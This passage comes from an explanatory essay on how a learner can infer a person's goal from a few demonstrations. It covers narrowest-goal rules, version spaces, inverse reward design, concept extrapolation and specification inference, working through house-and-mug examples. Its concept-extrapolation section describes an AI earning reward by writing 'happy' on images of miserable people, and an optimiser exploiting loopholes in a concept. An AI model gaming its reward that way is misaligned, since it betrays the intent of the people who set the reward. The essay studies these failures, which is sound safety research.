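The algorithm always stops, because only finitely many automata have *n* states or fewer. For formulas, checking whether one accepts less than another is harder. If the solver proposes a formula that accepts some sequence the current formula rejects, the algorithm discards the proposal and treats that sequence as a negative example.

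But the size limit can undo closure under intersection. "Red mug" and "red and empty" each require two values, but the goal that accepts only the objects fitting both, "red, empty mug", requires three. With a limit of two, the house has six narrowest goals instead of one.

| Most values allowed | Narrowest fitting goals | Objects each accepts | Goals that accept only empty mugs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
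| 1 | 4 | 8 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The algorithm returns only one of the narrowest rules. With a limit of two, five of the six possible answers accept something she doesn't want, so the rule it returns is no longer guaranteed not to be too broad.

The experiments suggest that this matters in practice. Roy and colleagues generated 10,000 positive sequences from each of 12 common formulas, then tried to recover each formula from its sequences. Their main method found a formula at least as narrow as the true one in only five cases. In the other seven, the formula it found accepted sequences that the true one rejects. Ties may explain some of these failures, but they also compared formulas only on short sequences to save time, so the method didn't always find a narrowest formula.

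They also applied the method to a simulated drone. One rule it found was that the drone never changed its heading (yaw) without also changing its sideways tilt (roll). This describes how the drone flew but not necessarily what its operator wanted, because the drone may have had no other way to turn.

### A goal too narrow to use

The narrowest goal requires everything the demonstrations have in common, including coincidences. Suppose the learner records 1,000 yes-or-no facts about each burrito that have nothing to do with quality, such as whether the cook was left-handed. If each is true of half of all good burritos, five burritos will agree by chance on about 62 of them. The chance that a sixth good burrito matches on all 62 is less than one in a quintillion. More demonstrations quickly remove these coincidences, leaving only about two after ten burritos. Rare but harmless features take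 more demonstrations to appear. If 1% of good burritos contain blue corn, there is a 90% chance that none of the ten does, and the learner will avoid blue corn just as it avoids poison.

Yudkowsky's requirement of simplicity should remove the coincidences from the rule, but it may remove the wrong clauses. "Made by a left-handed cook" and "not poisonous" both fit all five examples. A learner looking for a short rule that accepts as few burritos as possible would keep the first clause before the second, because the first excludes half of the burritos and the second excludes very few. The order might reverse if the learner counted every burrito it could make, since most of those may be inedible. Either way, the learner needs to know which differences matter to people, and it can't work that out from a rule's length or narrowness.

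In some tasks, an extremely narrow goal is enough. Sharma and Sun study a learner that accepts only the exact cases it has seen someone accept. The learner does well if nearly every suitable case can change into one of those accepted cases. Similarly, a robot that needs one mug can use a list of approved mugs as long as one of them is on the shelf.

### Goals outside the class, and loopholes

Find-S can fail badly if the true goal isn't a conjunction, as with the demonstrator who wants anything that is red or a mug. After she fetches a red, full bowl from the office, the only condition Find-S has left is "red". This is still safe, because she does want everything red. When she then fetches a blue, full mug from the office, Find-S drops "red" too and accepts all sixteen objects, including the blue bowl she refused at the start. That refusal would have revealed the error, but Find-S ignores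 refusals. A single mistaken demonstration can cause the same failure.

An almost perfect class of goals can also fail if something searches for its gaps. Attias and colleagues prove that the best goal in a class can have an error rate of zero on ordinary cases, yet be wrong at least half the time once cases are altered to get them accepted. This can happen because the best goal may differ from the true goal only on cases that never come up by chance, but that other cases can be turned into.

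Yudkowsky has a similar worry about conservative concepts. A powerful optimiser searches for the most extreme outcome that its concept allows, and even a simple, narrow concept might include a few dangerous ones. He suggests having the system flag unusual outcomes for a person to check. He also suggests counting an outcome as unusual if it is the only one within the concept that has some special property the optimiser is looking for. But anything the AI plans is special in that the AI planned it, so this definition might exclude everything.

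If the inferred goal lies inside the true one, it contains no loopholes, however hard the optimiser searches. A loophole means that one of the conditions has failed. Perhaps a demonstration was mistaken, the learner traded narrowness for simplicity, or the class of goals couldn't express what the demonstrator cared about. For example, a robot that can't detect weedkiller may infer the narrowest goal it can represent and still bring her a contaminated mug.

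## Keeping every goal that fits and acting where they agree

A learner doesn't have to know the demonstrator's goal to fetch something she wants. It can keep the whole version space, which here contains fifteen goals that fit the evidence equally well, and consider all of them when choosing what to do. If it settled on one goal, whether the narrowest in the house or "mug", it would discard the other fourteen.

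### Four ways to act on a set of goals

- Under *unanimity*, the learner does only what every fitting goal accepts.
- Under *averaging*, it gives each goal a probability and does whatever has the highest expected reward.
- Under *worst-case choice*, it rates each option by the fitting goal that scores it lowest, and picks the option with the best rating.
- It can also *ask* the demonstrator about cases on which the goals disagree.

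In the house, unanimity permits only a red, empty mug in the kitchen, which is also the only object the narrowest goal accepts. The two rules accept the same outcomes in any class of goals closed under intersection. The narrowest goal rejects the other 15 objects alike, but a learner that keeps every goal that fits can tell that the blue, full bowl in the office is certainly unwanted and that the other 14 are worth asking about.

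Four questions are enough to find the goal. The learner can find out whether it requires red by asking if the demonstrator would accept a blue, empty mug from the kitchen. Three more questions, each changing one other value of the demonstrated object, settle shape, fullness and room. Three questions would not always be enough, because there are fifteen possible goals and three yes-or-no answers have only eight combinations. Badly chosen questions take longer. For example, a red, full bowl in the office fits only the goal "red", so if the demonstrator refuses it, the learner eliminates just one goal.

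Unanimity is safer than the narrowest-goal rule when no single goal is the narrowest. This happens with lists such as "red or a mug", which an object satisfies by having any one of the values. A learner that picks one of the four narrowest lists may bring a red bowl to someone who wanted mugs. Unanimity permits only the demonstrated object, because no other object satisfies all four lists.

An averaging learner is more willing to act. Like Christiano's rule for burritos, it may bring a blue, empty mug that has a 7 in 15 chance of being right when no red one is left, depending on how bad a wrong object would be. A worst-case learner would bring nothing, as long as a wrong object is worse than none, because each of the 14 disputed objects is wrong under at least one goal that fits. With yes-or-no goals, worst-case choice is therefore equivalent to requiring unanimity.

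### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

*Knows What It Knows*, by Li, Littman and Walsh, studies learners that must be accurate whenever they make a prediction, but may instead say "I don't know" and then see the right answer. The work is intended for settings such as reinforcement learning, where a learner's actions affect which examples it sees.

With a finite list of goals and a demonstrator who makes no mistakes, a simple learner of this kind predicts when all the fitting goals agree and otherwise answers "I don't know". Each "I don't know" eliminates at least one goal once the learner sees the right answer. A learner that starts with N goals can therefore answer "I don't know" at most N − 1 times.

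For the house this limit is 14, and a learner can reach it if it meets the objects in an unlucky order. Suppose the demonstrator wants only red, empty mugs in the kitchen, and the learner first meets the objects that share one value with such a mug, then those that share two, then three. Each time the demonstrator rejects an object, she eliminates exactly one goal, so the learner has to ask her about all 14. A learner that always predicted with the majority of the remaining goals would make at most 3 mistakes, whatever the order, because each mistake would eliminate more than half of them. The extra questions are worth asking if a mistake means getting weedkiller, but not if it only means getting an unwanted bowl.

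The limit of N − 1 holds for any sequence of cases, even one designed to confuse the learner, so it covers the new situations in which goal misgeneralization happens.

In *selective classification*, the learner gets its examples in advance and may then decline to classify some new cases, without being told the right answer for them. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) analyse how much *coverage* (the share of cases it does classify) a learner must give up for greater accuracy. If the examples contain no errors and the true goal is among those the learner considers, a learner that classifies only where all the fitting goals agree is never wrong. How often it abstains depends on the number of examples, and a rough limit for the house can be worked out in three steps.

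1. After *m* random verdicts, the objects still in dispute are all ones the learner hasn't seen.
2. For any given set of objects that makes up at least a fraction ε of cases, the chance that *m* random cases all miss it is at most (1 − ε)ᵐ.
3. There are 2¹⁶ sets of objects, so the chance that the disputed objects make up at least a fraction ε of cases is at most 2¹⁶(1 − ε)ᵐ.

With 134 verdicts, we can be 95% confident that the learner will abstain on less than 10% of new cases. With four verdicts, the calculated limit is 97%. As with the tightest rectangle, this limit assumes that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. The guarantee against errors holds even if they don't.

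### Regions that every fitting constraint leaves safe

Roboticists have applied the same idea to forbidden regions. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) infers which places a robot must avoid from the paths a demonstrator takes. A safe path shows only that the places on it are safe. But if the demonstrator takes the shortest safe path to her destination, any shorter path must cross something unsafe. The method generates these shorter paths and uses them as negative examples, so nobody has to demonstrate an unsafe path.

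Chou and colleagues illustrate this with a grid of 25 cells and a U-shaped obstacle. Before any demonstrations, there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. The number that still fit the demonstrations falls as follows.

| Demonstrations | Sets that fit the safe paths | Sets that also fit the generated unsafe paths |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
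| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The four safe paths leave 8 cells unvisited, and any combination of these could be unsafe, so 2⁸ = 256 sets fit. These sets agree only on the cells the demonstrator crossed. With the generated paths, six of the eight cells are unsafe in every set that fits. At least one of the other two must also be unsafe, but no demonstration could show which, because no task has a shorter path that goes through only one of them.

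To find where the sets agree without listing them all, the method takes each cell in turn, assumes it is safe, and searches for an unsafe set that fits. If there is none, the cell is certainly unsafe.

However, the demonstrations can reveal only the outer edge of an obstacle. To prove that a cell is unsafe, the learner needs a path shorter than the demonstrated one on which every other point is known to be safe, so the path can go only one step into the obstacle. Someone who walks around a table shows that its edge is in the way, but not what is in the middle.

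Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020), in *Learning Constraints from Locally-Optimal Demonstrations under Cost Function Uncertainty*, extend the approach to demonstrators whose paths are only better than similar paths, and whose preferences the learner doesn't fully know. The system labels any point a planner queries "safe" if no fitting constraint forbids it, "unsafe" if all of them do, and "unsure" otherwise. A robot that stays within the safe points can't break the true constraint, provided that constraint is among those considered.

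Later that year, the same researchers reported that this guaranteed-safe region can be "tiny or disconnected", leaving the robot no way to its destination. In a cluttered home, for example, a robot arm has no guaranteed-safe path unless the demonstrations have revealed each of the many obstacles. In *Uncertainty-Aware Constraint Learning for Adaptive Safe Motion Planning from Demonstrations*, Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2020) present a method that gives each fitting constraint a probability. It plans a path that is safe with at least a chosen probability, and replans when the robot detects something on the way. On problems with a seven-jointed arm and a quadrotor, it was safer and more efficient than the alternatives they tried. The researchers therefore replaced strict unanimity with a form of averaging once the tasks became realistic. The robot can now reach its destination, but its safety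 depends on probabilities that come partly from assumptions made before the first demonstration.

### Planning for the worst fitting reward

A reward function has the same weakness as a demonstration, because its designer writes it with certain situations in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) propose treating the function as evidence of what she wants rather than as a definition. In their example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. There is no lava where she tests the robot, and her reward function doesn't mention it.

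The method assumes that Alice is more likely to write a reward function if it produces behaviour she would like in the test environment. It uses this assumption to calculate the probability of each possible true reward function. Any value for lava would have led to the same behaviour in her tests, so the evidence doesn't favour one value over another.

Suppose the robot loses 1 point for each step. It can take a short route of four steps, one of them across lava, or a long route of eight steps on dirt. The value of stepping on lava is equally likely to be −20, 0 or 20.

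| Route | Average reward | Worst-case reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| short, across lava | −4 | −24 |
| long, on dirt | −8 | −8 |

A robot that averages over the possible reward functions crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging ignores the uncertainty, since it gives the same plan as replacing all those functions with their mean. Here the robot treats unfamiliar ground like ground it knows to be harmless. Averaging would work if the robot initially believed that unfamiliar ground was probably bad, but somebody would have to supply that belief. The researchers instead have the robot sample reward functions from those that remain probable and choose the path that does best under the worst of them.

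A technical problem with worst-case choice is that the result depends on which option is set to score zero. Only differences in reward matter, so one can shift each fitting reward function to make a particular option score zero under all of them. That option becomes the default, and the robot will choose it unless an alternative scores above zero under every function. In preliminary trials, the robot's typical behaviour in the training environment worked best as the zero point, though the researchers expected the right choice to vary with the situation. Another solution is to measure each plan against the best one available under the same goal, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues do when they train agents by minimax regret.

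In the main experiments, the researchers trained robots on grids of dirt and grass, then tested them on grids with 5% lava. The worst-case robot entered lava less often than one that took the written reward literally, even when it had no lava detector and relied on 50 raw measurements of the ground. Reward functions that penalised lava's unusual readings fitted the evidence as well as the one the designer wrote, so the robot took them into account. All the methods did worse when a classifier first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target, because it sometimes labelled lava as the target.

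A robot that plans for the worst case avoids everything unfamiliar, even "a giant pot of gold", to use the paper's example. The researchers expect that robots will need to ask their designers further questions, because a robot can't learn which unfamiliar things are good just by being cautious.

### Acceptable outputs without knowing the rule

Gold's learner has to identify the goal from positive examples. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) studied an easier task, in which every output from some point on must be new and acceptable. They showed that a learner can do this for any list of candidate goals, even an infinite one, if each goal accepts infinitely many outcomes.

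In easy cases, a learner can do enough by acting only where all the fitting goals agree. Suppose a demonstrator picks from an endless catalogue of numbered mugs, and her goal is to have every mug from some starting number on, or every second one, or every third, and so on. After she has picked mugs 3 and 7, the learner can't tell whether she wants every mug, every second or every fourth. But every goal that fits her picks includes mugs 11, 15 and 19, so the learner can bring her those.

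Unanimity fails if her goal can also include any finite number of extra mugs. Mugs 3 and 7 might both be extras, so no other mug is acceptable under every fitting goal. The learner can still take the two highest numbers it has seen and add their difference to the higher one. This always works once she has shown it all the extras and moved on to higher numbers. Before then, the learner may produce unwanted mugs, and it can never tell whether that stage has ended.

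The general method works for any list of goals.

1. After *t* demonstrations, consider the first *t* goals on the list, and discard those that don't fit.
2. Find the goals that lie inside every fitting goal earlier on the list.
3. Take the last of these, and produce something new that it accepts.

Any earlier goal that doesn't contain the true one eventually conflicts with a demonstration. Once they all have, the true goal always passes the test in step 2. Any later goal that passes must lie inside the true goal, so everything the learner produces is acceptable.

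A learner using this approach may keep moving to narrower goals, so that the share of acceptable outcomes it produces shrinks toward zero. Kleinberg and Wei (2025), in *Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration*, found a method that produces at least half of the acceptable outcomes in the long run. No method can guarantee more, because a demonstrator can show about half of them before the learner produces them.

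They also considered a demonstrator who never shows some of the things she wants. Suppose each candidate goal accepts every mug except one, and she dislikes some odd-numbered mug but only ever shows even-numbered ones. The learner can't discover which mug she dislikes, so any single goal it picks may accept that mug. But it can again require unanimity, this time among a growing part of the list. It brings mugs that the first ten candidates all accept, then the first eleven, and so on. Eventually this group includes the true goal, and from then on the learner makes no mistakes.

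These results are of little help when the learner has only a handful of demonstrations. Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that for a finite list of goals, some fixed number of different examples is always enough. For an infinite list there may be no such number, and the learner gets no feedback on its early mistakes. *Language Generation in the Limit: Complexity Barriers and Implications for Learning* (Arenas, Barceló and colleagues, 2025) shows that the number of examples needed can be infeasibly large even for regular languages, which a simple automaton can recognise.

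### Showing a person the rival goals

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, proposes that an AI should generate rival goals when its situation changes, so that a person can choose between them. He calls this way of extending a goal to new situations *concept extrapolation*. In AXRP's *Concept Extrapolation with Stuart Armstrong*, a podcast interview, he gives the example of an AI that earns reward for images of smiling people. Every smiling image has "happy" written on it, and every other image has "sad". Once the AI can change the text, it could earn the reward by writing "happy" on a picture of someone miserable. Armstrong wants it to notice that the expression and the text no longer go together, and to produce one goal for each.

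This doesn't require listing every goal that fits. A picture has hundreds of features that could explain its label, such as the left-hand curve of a digit. Armstrong suggests looking at new, unlabelled pictures to see which of these features occur without each other. If two features still always occur together, the AI doesn't need to choose between them yet.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested the proposal on the game in which an agent learns to run to the right instead of to the coin. Their system explored 50 new levels without reward, with the coin in random places. It then produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. The researchers tested each agent on 50,000 levels.

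| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
| --- | --- |
| moves right, with random jumps | 55.5% |
| standard training | 59.1% |
| pursues the average of the two candidates | 65.4% |
| pursues the candidate a person chose | 71.7% |

The person's answer added about 6 percentage points over averaging. It is less clear how much of the remaining gain came from having the right goal, because the agent that followed the person's choice also practised in the new levels for 100,000 steps, using its own estimate of the reward, and the standard agent did not. The algorithm is proprietary, and the game has two obvious rival goals that a person can easily tell apart. In the interview, Armstrong says it is easy to construct cases where extrapolation fails, mainly because there are too many options and a bad choice does too much harm.

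Armstrong (2026), in *Value generalisation Theory of Change*, sets out a plan to develop the idea further under the name *value generalisation*. He wants an AI to recognise when a situation has changed in a way that matters to people's values, stop, and work out which concepts are relevant so that it can ask a useful question. Over time, it should need to ask less often. For a learner that keeps every fitting goal, the hardest step is probably choosing the question, since the goals disagree in a great many ways and the learner has to find the few that matter.

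### A missing goal and too many rivals

All the guarantees for unanimity assume that the true goal is in the set. Suppose the demonstrator shares the house and wants her own crockery, the red mugs and the blue bowls, as long as it is empty. She fetches a red, empty mug and then a blue, empty bowl, both from the kitchen. Only three conjunctions fit: "empty", "in the kitchen" and "empty, in the kitchen". All three accept a red, empty bowl in the kitchen, so the learner brings it without asking, even though it belongs to her housemate.

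If the version space were empty, the learner could tell that something was wrong, but here three goals still fit. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say their method has the same weakness. If their robot perceived the ground only as amounts of red, green and blue, probably none of the reward functions it considered would match what the designer wanted.

In *Agnostic Selective Classification*, Wiener and El-Yaniv (2011) consider a learner whose hypothesis class may not contain the truth. They show that, under certain conditions, the learner can match the best hypothesis in its class on every case it classifies, and abstain less as it gets more data. This doesn't help with the crockery, because even the best conjunction is wrong about some of it.

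Considering more goals is the obvious remedy, but the goals that fit then agree on less. If any set of objects can be a goal, the sets that fit the original evidence agree only on the two objects the learner has seen. The fifteen conjunctions agree on no more than those two objects, but they make questions and demonstrations far more informative than arbitrary sets do.

| | Fifteen conjunctions | All 16,384 sets |
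| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions needed to settle the goal | at most 4 | 14 |
| Unseen objects that become certainly acceptable if she also fetches a blue, empty mug from the office | 2 | 0 |

If any set can be a goal, a learner that acts only where all the fitting goals agree may do only what the demonstrator has already approved, just as if it had inferred the narrowest goal. If no two situations were exactly alike, it could do nothing.

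Some grue-like rivals are harmless. "A mug until 2030 and a bowl after that" accepts the same objects as "mug" until 2030, so the learner can keep both goals and ask which one is meant when the date arrives. Rivals that disagree about the next case, such as "any mug except the next one", are a problem. Every new mug has such a rival, and under strict unanimity a single rival is enough to stop the learner from acting.

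The pessimistic imitator of Cohen and colleagues avoids this by requiring agreement only among the leading hypotheses. "Any mug except the next one" would probably not be among them, because it takes longer to describe than "mug". But the learner then relies again on description length, and on the language in which the descriptions are written. It could drop the true goal because its description is too long, as when the demonstrator wants any mug except the one with a crack.

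## What the learner must assume about the demonstrator

All the rules so far start by checking which goals fit the evidence. A learner using this check ignores why the demonstrator fetched those objects and not others, and assumes that she fetched what she wanted. With explicit assumptions about how she chose the objects or whether she fetched what she wanted, a learner can infer much more from three demonstrations, but it can also make much larger errors.

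### Where the demonstrations came from

The demonstrator may have picked the red, empty mug at random from everything she would accept, which psychologists call *strong sampling*. Or she may have noticed the mug for some unrelated reason, such as its place at the front of the shelf, and merely approved of it, which they call *weak sampling*.

Under weak sampling, every goal that accepts the mug predicts her approval equally well, so the demonstration only eliminates the goals that reject the mug. Under strong sampling, it also matters how many things each goal accepts.

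1. If a goal h accepts |h| objects and she picks one at random, each of them has a probability of 1/|h|.
2. If she picks n times independently, the probability of any particular series of accepted objects is (1/|h|)ⁿ.
3. By Bayes' rule, the probability of h after the demonstrations is proportional to its prior probability times (1/|h|)ⁿ.
4. A goal that accepts half as many objects as another therefore doubles its relative probability with each demonstration that fits both.

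This is the *size principle*. Suppose the fifteen goals that fit in the house were equally likely beforehand, and the refusal only ruled out the empty list. Under strong sampling, three identical demonstrations have the following effect.

| Objects accepted | Number of goals | Probability of the three demonstrations under each | Resulting probability of each goal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 4 | 1/512 | 0.001 |
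| 4 | 6 | 1/64 | 0.010 |
| 2 | 4 | 1/8 | 0.078 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.62 |

Under strong sampling, the seven goals that don't require red have a combined probability of 0.11, which is the chance that she would accept a blue mug that matches in every other way. Under weak sampling, with the same evidence and priors, that chance is 7/15, or about 0.47, and the narrowest goal has a probability of 1/15, or about 0.07. After ten identical trips, the strong-sampling learner would be 99.6% sure of the narrowest goal, while the weak-sampling learner would still be 7% sure.

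Varied demonstrations make the assumption more useful. If she fetches the original mug, then a blue one that otherwise matches, then a red one from the office, only the goals "mug", "empty" and "empty mug" still fit. Strong sampling gives "empty mug" a probability of 0.8, because someone who wanted any mug would probably have brought a full one by now. Weak sampling gives it one third.

A learner can also be unsure how the demonstrator chose, and repetition is strong evidence for a narrow goal only if nothing else would explain it. Suppose the learner starts out thinking it equally likely that she picks suitable objects at random or habitually takes the nearest one, and the nearest object is always the same red, empty mug. Three identical trips are certain under all fifteen goals if she takes the nearest object, but unlikely under most goals if she picks at random, with an average probability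 of about 0.11. The learner should therefore be 90% confident that she was taking the nearest mug. The narrowest goal ends up at 0.12 and the blue mug at 0.43, close to the weak-sampling figures.

### How people generalise from a few examples

People seem to use something like the size principle, at least some of the time. *Generalization, similarity, and Bayesian inference* (Tenenbaum and Griffiths, 2001) presents a general theory of such inferences, meant to apply both to a doctor working out which hormone levels are healthy and to a robin working out which worms are good to eat.

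Tenenbaum studied people with a number game, in which a short computer program accepts or rejects each number according to a simple concept, such as "odd" or "between 30 and 45". The lecture slides *Computational Cognitive Science Lecture 9* describe a version in which the numbers run from 1 to 100 and the player sees a few random examples of the concept. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64, which are all even but also all powers of two. There are 50 even numbers in the range and six powers of two from 2 to 64, so each example favours "powers of two" over "even" by a factor of about 8. One example might not overcome a prior preference for "even", but the four together favour "powers of two" by about 4,800 to 1.

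This would explain a pattern that Tenenbaum reports. With few examples, people tend to accept numbers according to how similar they are to the examples, and with more examples they tend to follow a rule. Averaging over all the concepts that fit the examples can produce both behaviors. After one example, many concepts are still plausible, and each one that includes a number makes people somewhat more likely to accept it. After four, one concept has nearly all the probability, so people accept the numbers it includes and reject the rest.

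In another study, Tenenbaum had people learn rectangles from positive examples. A rectangle is like the ranges of height and width within which a demonstrator accepts mugs. Considering only height, suppose she has accepted n mugs ranging from 8 to 10 cm tall. If every interval was equally likely beforehand, then under strong sampling the probability that a mug d cm taller than the tallest is also acceptable is (r/(r + d))ⁿ⁻², where r is the range so far and n is at least 3. For an 11 cm mug, that is 0.67 after three examples and 0.04 after ten. A learner that uses the size principle therefore comes to agree only gradually with the narrowest goal, which excludes this mug from the start. Under weak sampling, extra mugs inside the same range would not change this probability.

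However, people don't apply the size principle reliably. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they followed it more often when he made strong sampling explicit than when sampling was weak or unspecified, but even then they didn't follow it consistently. So a demonstrator who expects the learner to read her choices as a person would can't count on either of them to calculate precisely.

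### Demonstrators who teach

A demonstrator may also choose her examples to be informative. For example, the two empty mugs, a red one from the kitchen and a blue one from the office, are enough to teach Find-S the goal "empty mug". A learner that knows she is teaching can infer that anything she kept the same must be required, because otherwise she would have varied it.

| How the learner thinks she chose | Narrowest goal, after three identical mugs | Blue mug acceptable, after three identical mugs | "Empty mug", after the teaching pair |
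| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| for unrelated reasons | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| at random from what she accepts | 0.62 | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| to teach | 1 | 0 | 1 |

If the learner assumes that the demonstrator is choosing examples to teach the goal, and she is, two demonstrations are enough to identify it. But if she wants any empty mug and takes the nearest one three times, and all three happen to be red, the learner becomes certain that she wants only red mugs. If she later fetches a blue mug, no goal fits all her choices under the learner's assumption, because the narrow goal excludes the blue mug and a teacher with a broader goal would have varied her examples from the start.

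The opposite mistake is to assume that her examples came up for unrelated reasons when she is teaching. After the teaching pair, the learner still has three candidates, and it can find the right one with at most two questions, by asking whether she would accept a full mug and, if not, an empty bowl. A learner that can ask questions therefore seems to have a good reason to wait for some evidence of teaching before assuming it.

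A learner who mistakes the demonstrator for a teacher can also infer too broad a goal. Suppose the learner expects her to point out anything dangerous. If she never mentions weedkiller because she has never thought about it, the learner will conclude that weedkiller doesn't matter. A learner who didn't expect warnings would conclude nothing from her silence.

### Inferring the rules of a task

Roboticists have built the size principle into systems that learn longer tasks. *Supervised Bayesian Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Shah, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) considers rules that combine three kinds of clause: conditions that must always hold, steps that must eventually happen, and orders in which steps must happen. Each clause doubles the probability of a demonstration that satisfies the whole rule. Each required value in the house has the same effect, because it halves the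 number of matching objects. A demonstration that breaks a rule doesn't eliminate that rule, but the researchers set the penalty so that one violation cancels four successes.

An experiment compared two ways of scoring candidate rules. One score took account of the number of clauses in a rule, and the other ignored it, as weak sampling would. In the simulated task, an agent had to visit four places in a fixed order while avoiding threats. The score that ignored the number of clauses favoured simple rules that every demonstration satisfied but that left out much of the task. The score that counted clauses came closer to the complete rule.

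The researchers then recorded six people setting a dinner table, for a total of 71 demonstrations. The true rule was to keep one's wrists away from a centrepiece, put out the right items, and place the large plate, small plate and bowl in that order. Across the simulated task and the table-setting task, the inferred rules were up to 90% similar to the true ones, measured as the number of clauses two rules share divided by the number that appear in either.

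Most of the remaining errors were rules that were too narrow. Under one of two priors, the most probable rule after all 71 demonstrations also required the fork to go down before the spoon. People had used that order in 67 of the demonstrations, and the four exceptions offset only 16 of those. A robot that follows this extra clause still sets the table correctly. The extra clauses seem less harmless in a third test, on simulated air combat. For the objective "lose no more than a quarter of friendly aircraft", the inferred rule also required the strike aircraft to release their weapons, because the two often went together. A mission that turned back without losses would meet the objective but fail that rule.

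A follow-up, *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), addressed this weakness by letting the robot attempt the task and have a teacher judge the result. The learner saw two demonstrations of a simulated task, followed by one to six more cases, which were either further demonstrations or judged attempts. For each attempt, the robot chose the behaviour it estimated had closest to a 50% chance of being acceptable. Both kinds of training made the learner about equally confident, but the rules it learned from demonstrations alone were less like the true ones. The paper suggests that identical demonstrations pushed the learner towards rules with too many clauses. Three trips for the same mug have the same effect on the strong-sampling learner.

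In another trial of the method, 27 people each gave a real robot two demonstrations of setting a table and judged three of its attempts. The robot then set the table acceptably in every test. Its most probable rule was exactly right for 14 of the 21 people who taught the simpler task, but for only two of the six whose task included optional items. So the robot often behaved correctly without having inferred exactly the right goal. Optional items are a hard case for the size principle because if a few demonstrations all happen to include an optional fork, the fork looks required.

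### Counting against random behaviour

Doubling the score for every clause treats all clauses as equally demanding. The maximum-entropy method of Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues instead measures how hard a goal is to satisfy by accident. If a share q of n demonstrations satisfies a goal, and random actions would satisfy it with probability r, the goal gets a weight of exp(nD), where

D = q ln(q/r) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − r)).

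When every demonstration succeeds, the weight is (1/r)ⁿ. If random actions in the house pick each of the sixteen objects equally often, r is |h|/16 and the method gives the same answer as the size principle. But if the kitchen is so full of red, empty mugs that nine out of ten random grabs would produce one, three demonstrations of fetching one are only weak evidence for the narrowest goal, favouring it over any other by a factor of at most 1/0.9³, or about 1.4.

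The researchers prove that if one goal is a stricter version of another and the same demonstrations satisfy both, the stricter goal is at least as probable. They tested the method on a robot in a grid world, where the robot already had the goals of reaching a charging tile and avoiding lava. Five demonstrations were meant to teach it that after stepping in water it must visit a drying tile before recharging. The method picked this rule from 930 candidates. That is impressive for five examples, but the result comes from a single task, and the researchers had designed the list of candidates around it.

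The method also has to predict what a demonstrator would do when things go wrong. The original version is too optimistic because it lets the predicted demonstrator take future accidents into account before they happen. *Maximum Causal Entropy Specification Inference from Demonstrations* (Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia, 2019) corrects this and tests the new version on the same task with an agent that slipped to the left one time in 32. The method was given six unlabeled demonstrations, one of which failed because the agent kept slipping and ran out of time to dry off. The true task was still the most likely of the eight rules compared. Its log likelihood, relative to a demonstrator with no goal, was 27, compared with 15 for the runner-up, which left out the lava.

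In a smaller example, the only demonstration failed because wind blew the agent off course as it headed for a yellow tile. The corrected method rated "reach yellow and avoid red" more than three times as likely as each alternative, while the original method ranked it last. A learner can therefore infer a goal it has never seen anyone achieve, if it correctly models how the demonstrator plans.

### Planners and rewards

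Wind is easy to model as a reason a demonstrator missed her goal, because anyone can measure how often it blows. But demonstrators also make mistakes of their own. A demonstrator who wants an empty mug may keep forgetting to look inside, and she then behaves just like someone who doesn't mind a full one.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask whether a learner could work out both what a person wants and how she plans. They define her *planner* as the process that turns a reward function into behaviour, including all her rationality and biases. They give the learner the best possible evidence, her complete *policy*, π, which specifies what she would do in every possible situation. A planner p and a reward function R are compatible with the policy if p(R) = π.

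Every reward function can be paired with a planner that produces the demonstrator's policy π, because one possible planner ignores the reward and always produces π. So her behaviour alone rules out no reward function. More demonstrations can't help, because the learner already predicts her perfectly. Unlike grue-like rivals, which disagree about some future case, compatible planner-reward pairs predict the same behaviour in every case. Here are five pairs that might describe the same person.

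| Planner | Reward | What this means in the house |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fairly competent, with some biases | what she really values | she wants empty mugs and sometimes forgets to look inside |
| does π whatever the reward is | 0 for everything | she wants nothing and fetches mugs by reflex |
| takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | she wants to do exactly what she does, lapses included |
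| takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | she wants to avoid everything she does, and always fails |
| the first planner, reversed | the first reward, reversed | she hates empty mugs and is as bad at avoiding them as the first person is good at getting them |

Armstrong and Mindermann call the second, third and fourth pairs degenerate. None is a plausible account of a person, and the obvious way to exclude them is to prefer simple explanations.

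### Why the simplest explanation is no help

Their main result is that this preference favours the wrong pairs. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity.

1. Anyone who has a compatible pair can get the policy from it with a very short program that applies the planner to the reward. So no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
2. Starting from the policy, a very short program can also produce each of the three degenerate pairs. To make the first, for example, it wraps π in a planner that ignores its input and adds a reward of zero.
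3. The degenerate pairs are therefore within a small constant of the simplest pair there is.
4. A reasonable pair contains information that the policy lacks, because it also has to specify which of her actions are mistakes, and how bad they are.
5. So a learner that prefers simple pairs will prefer the degenerate ones.

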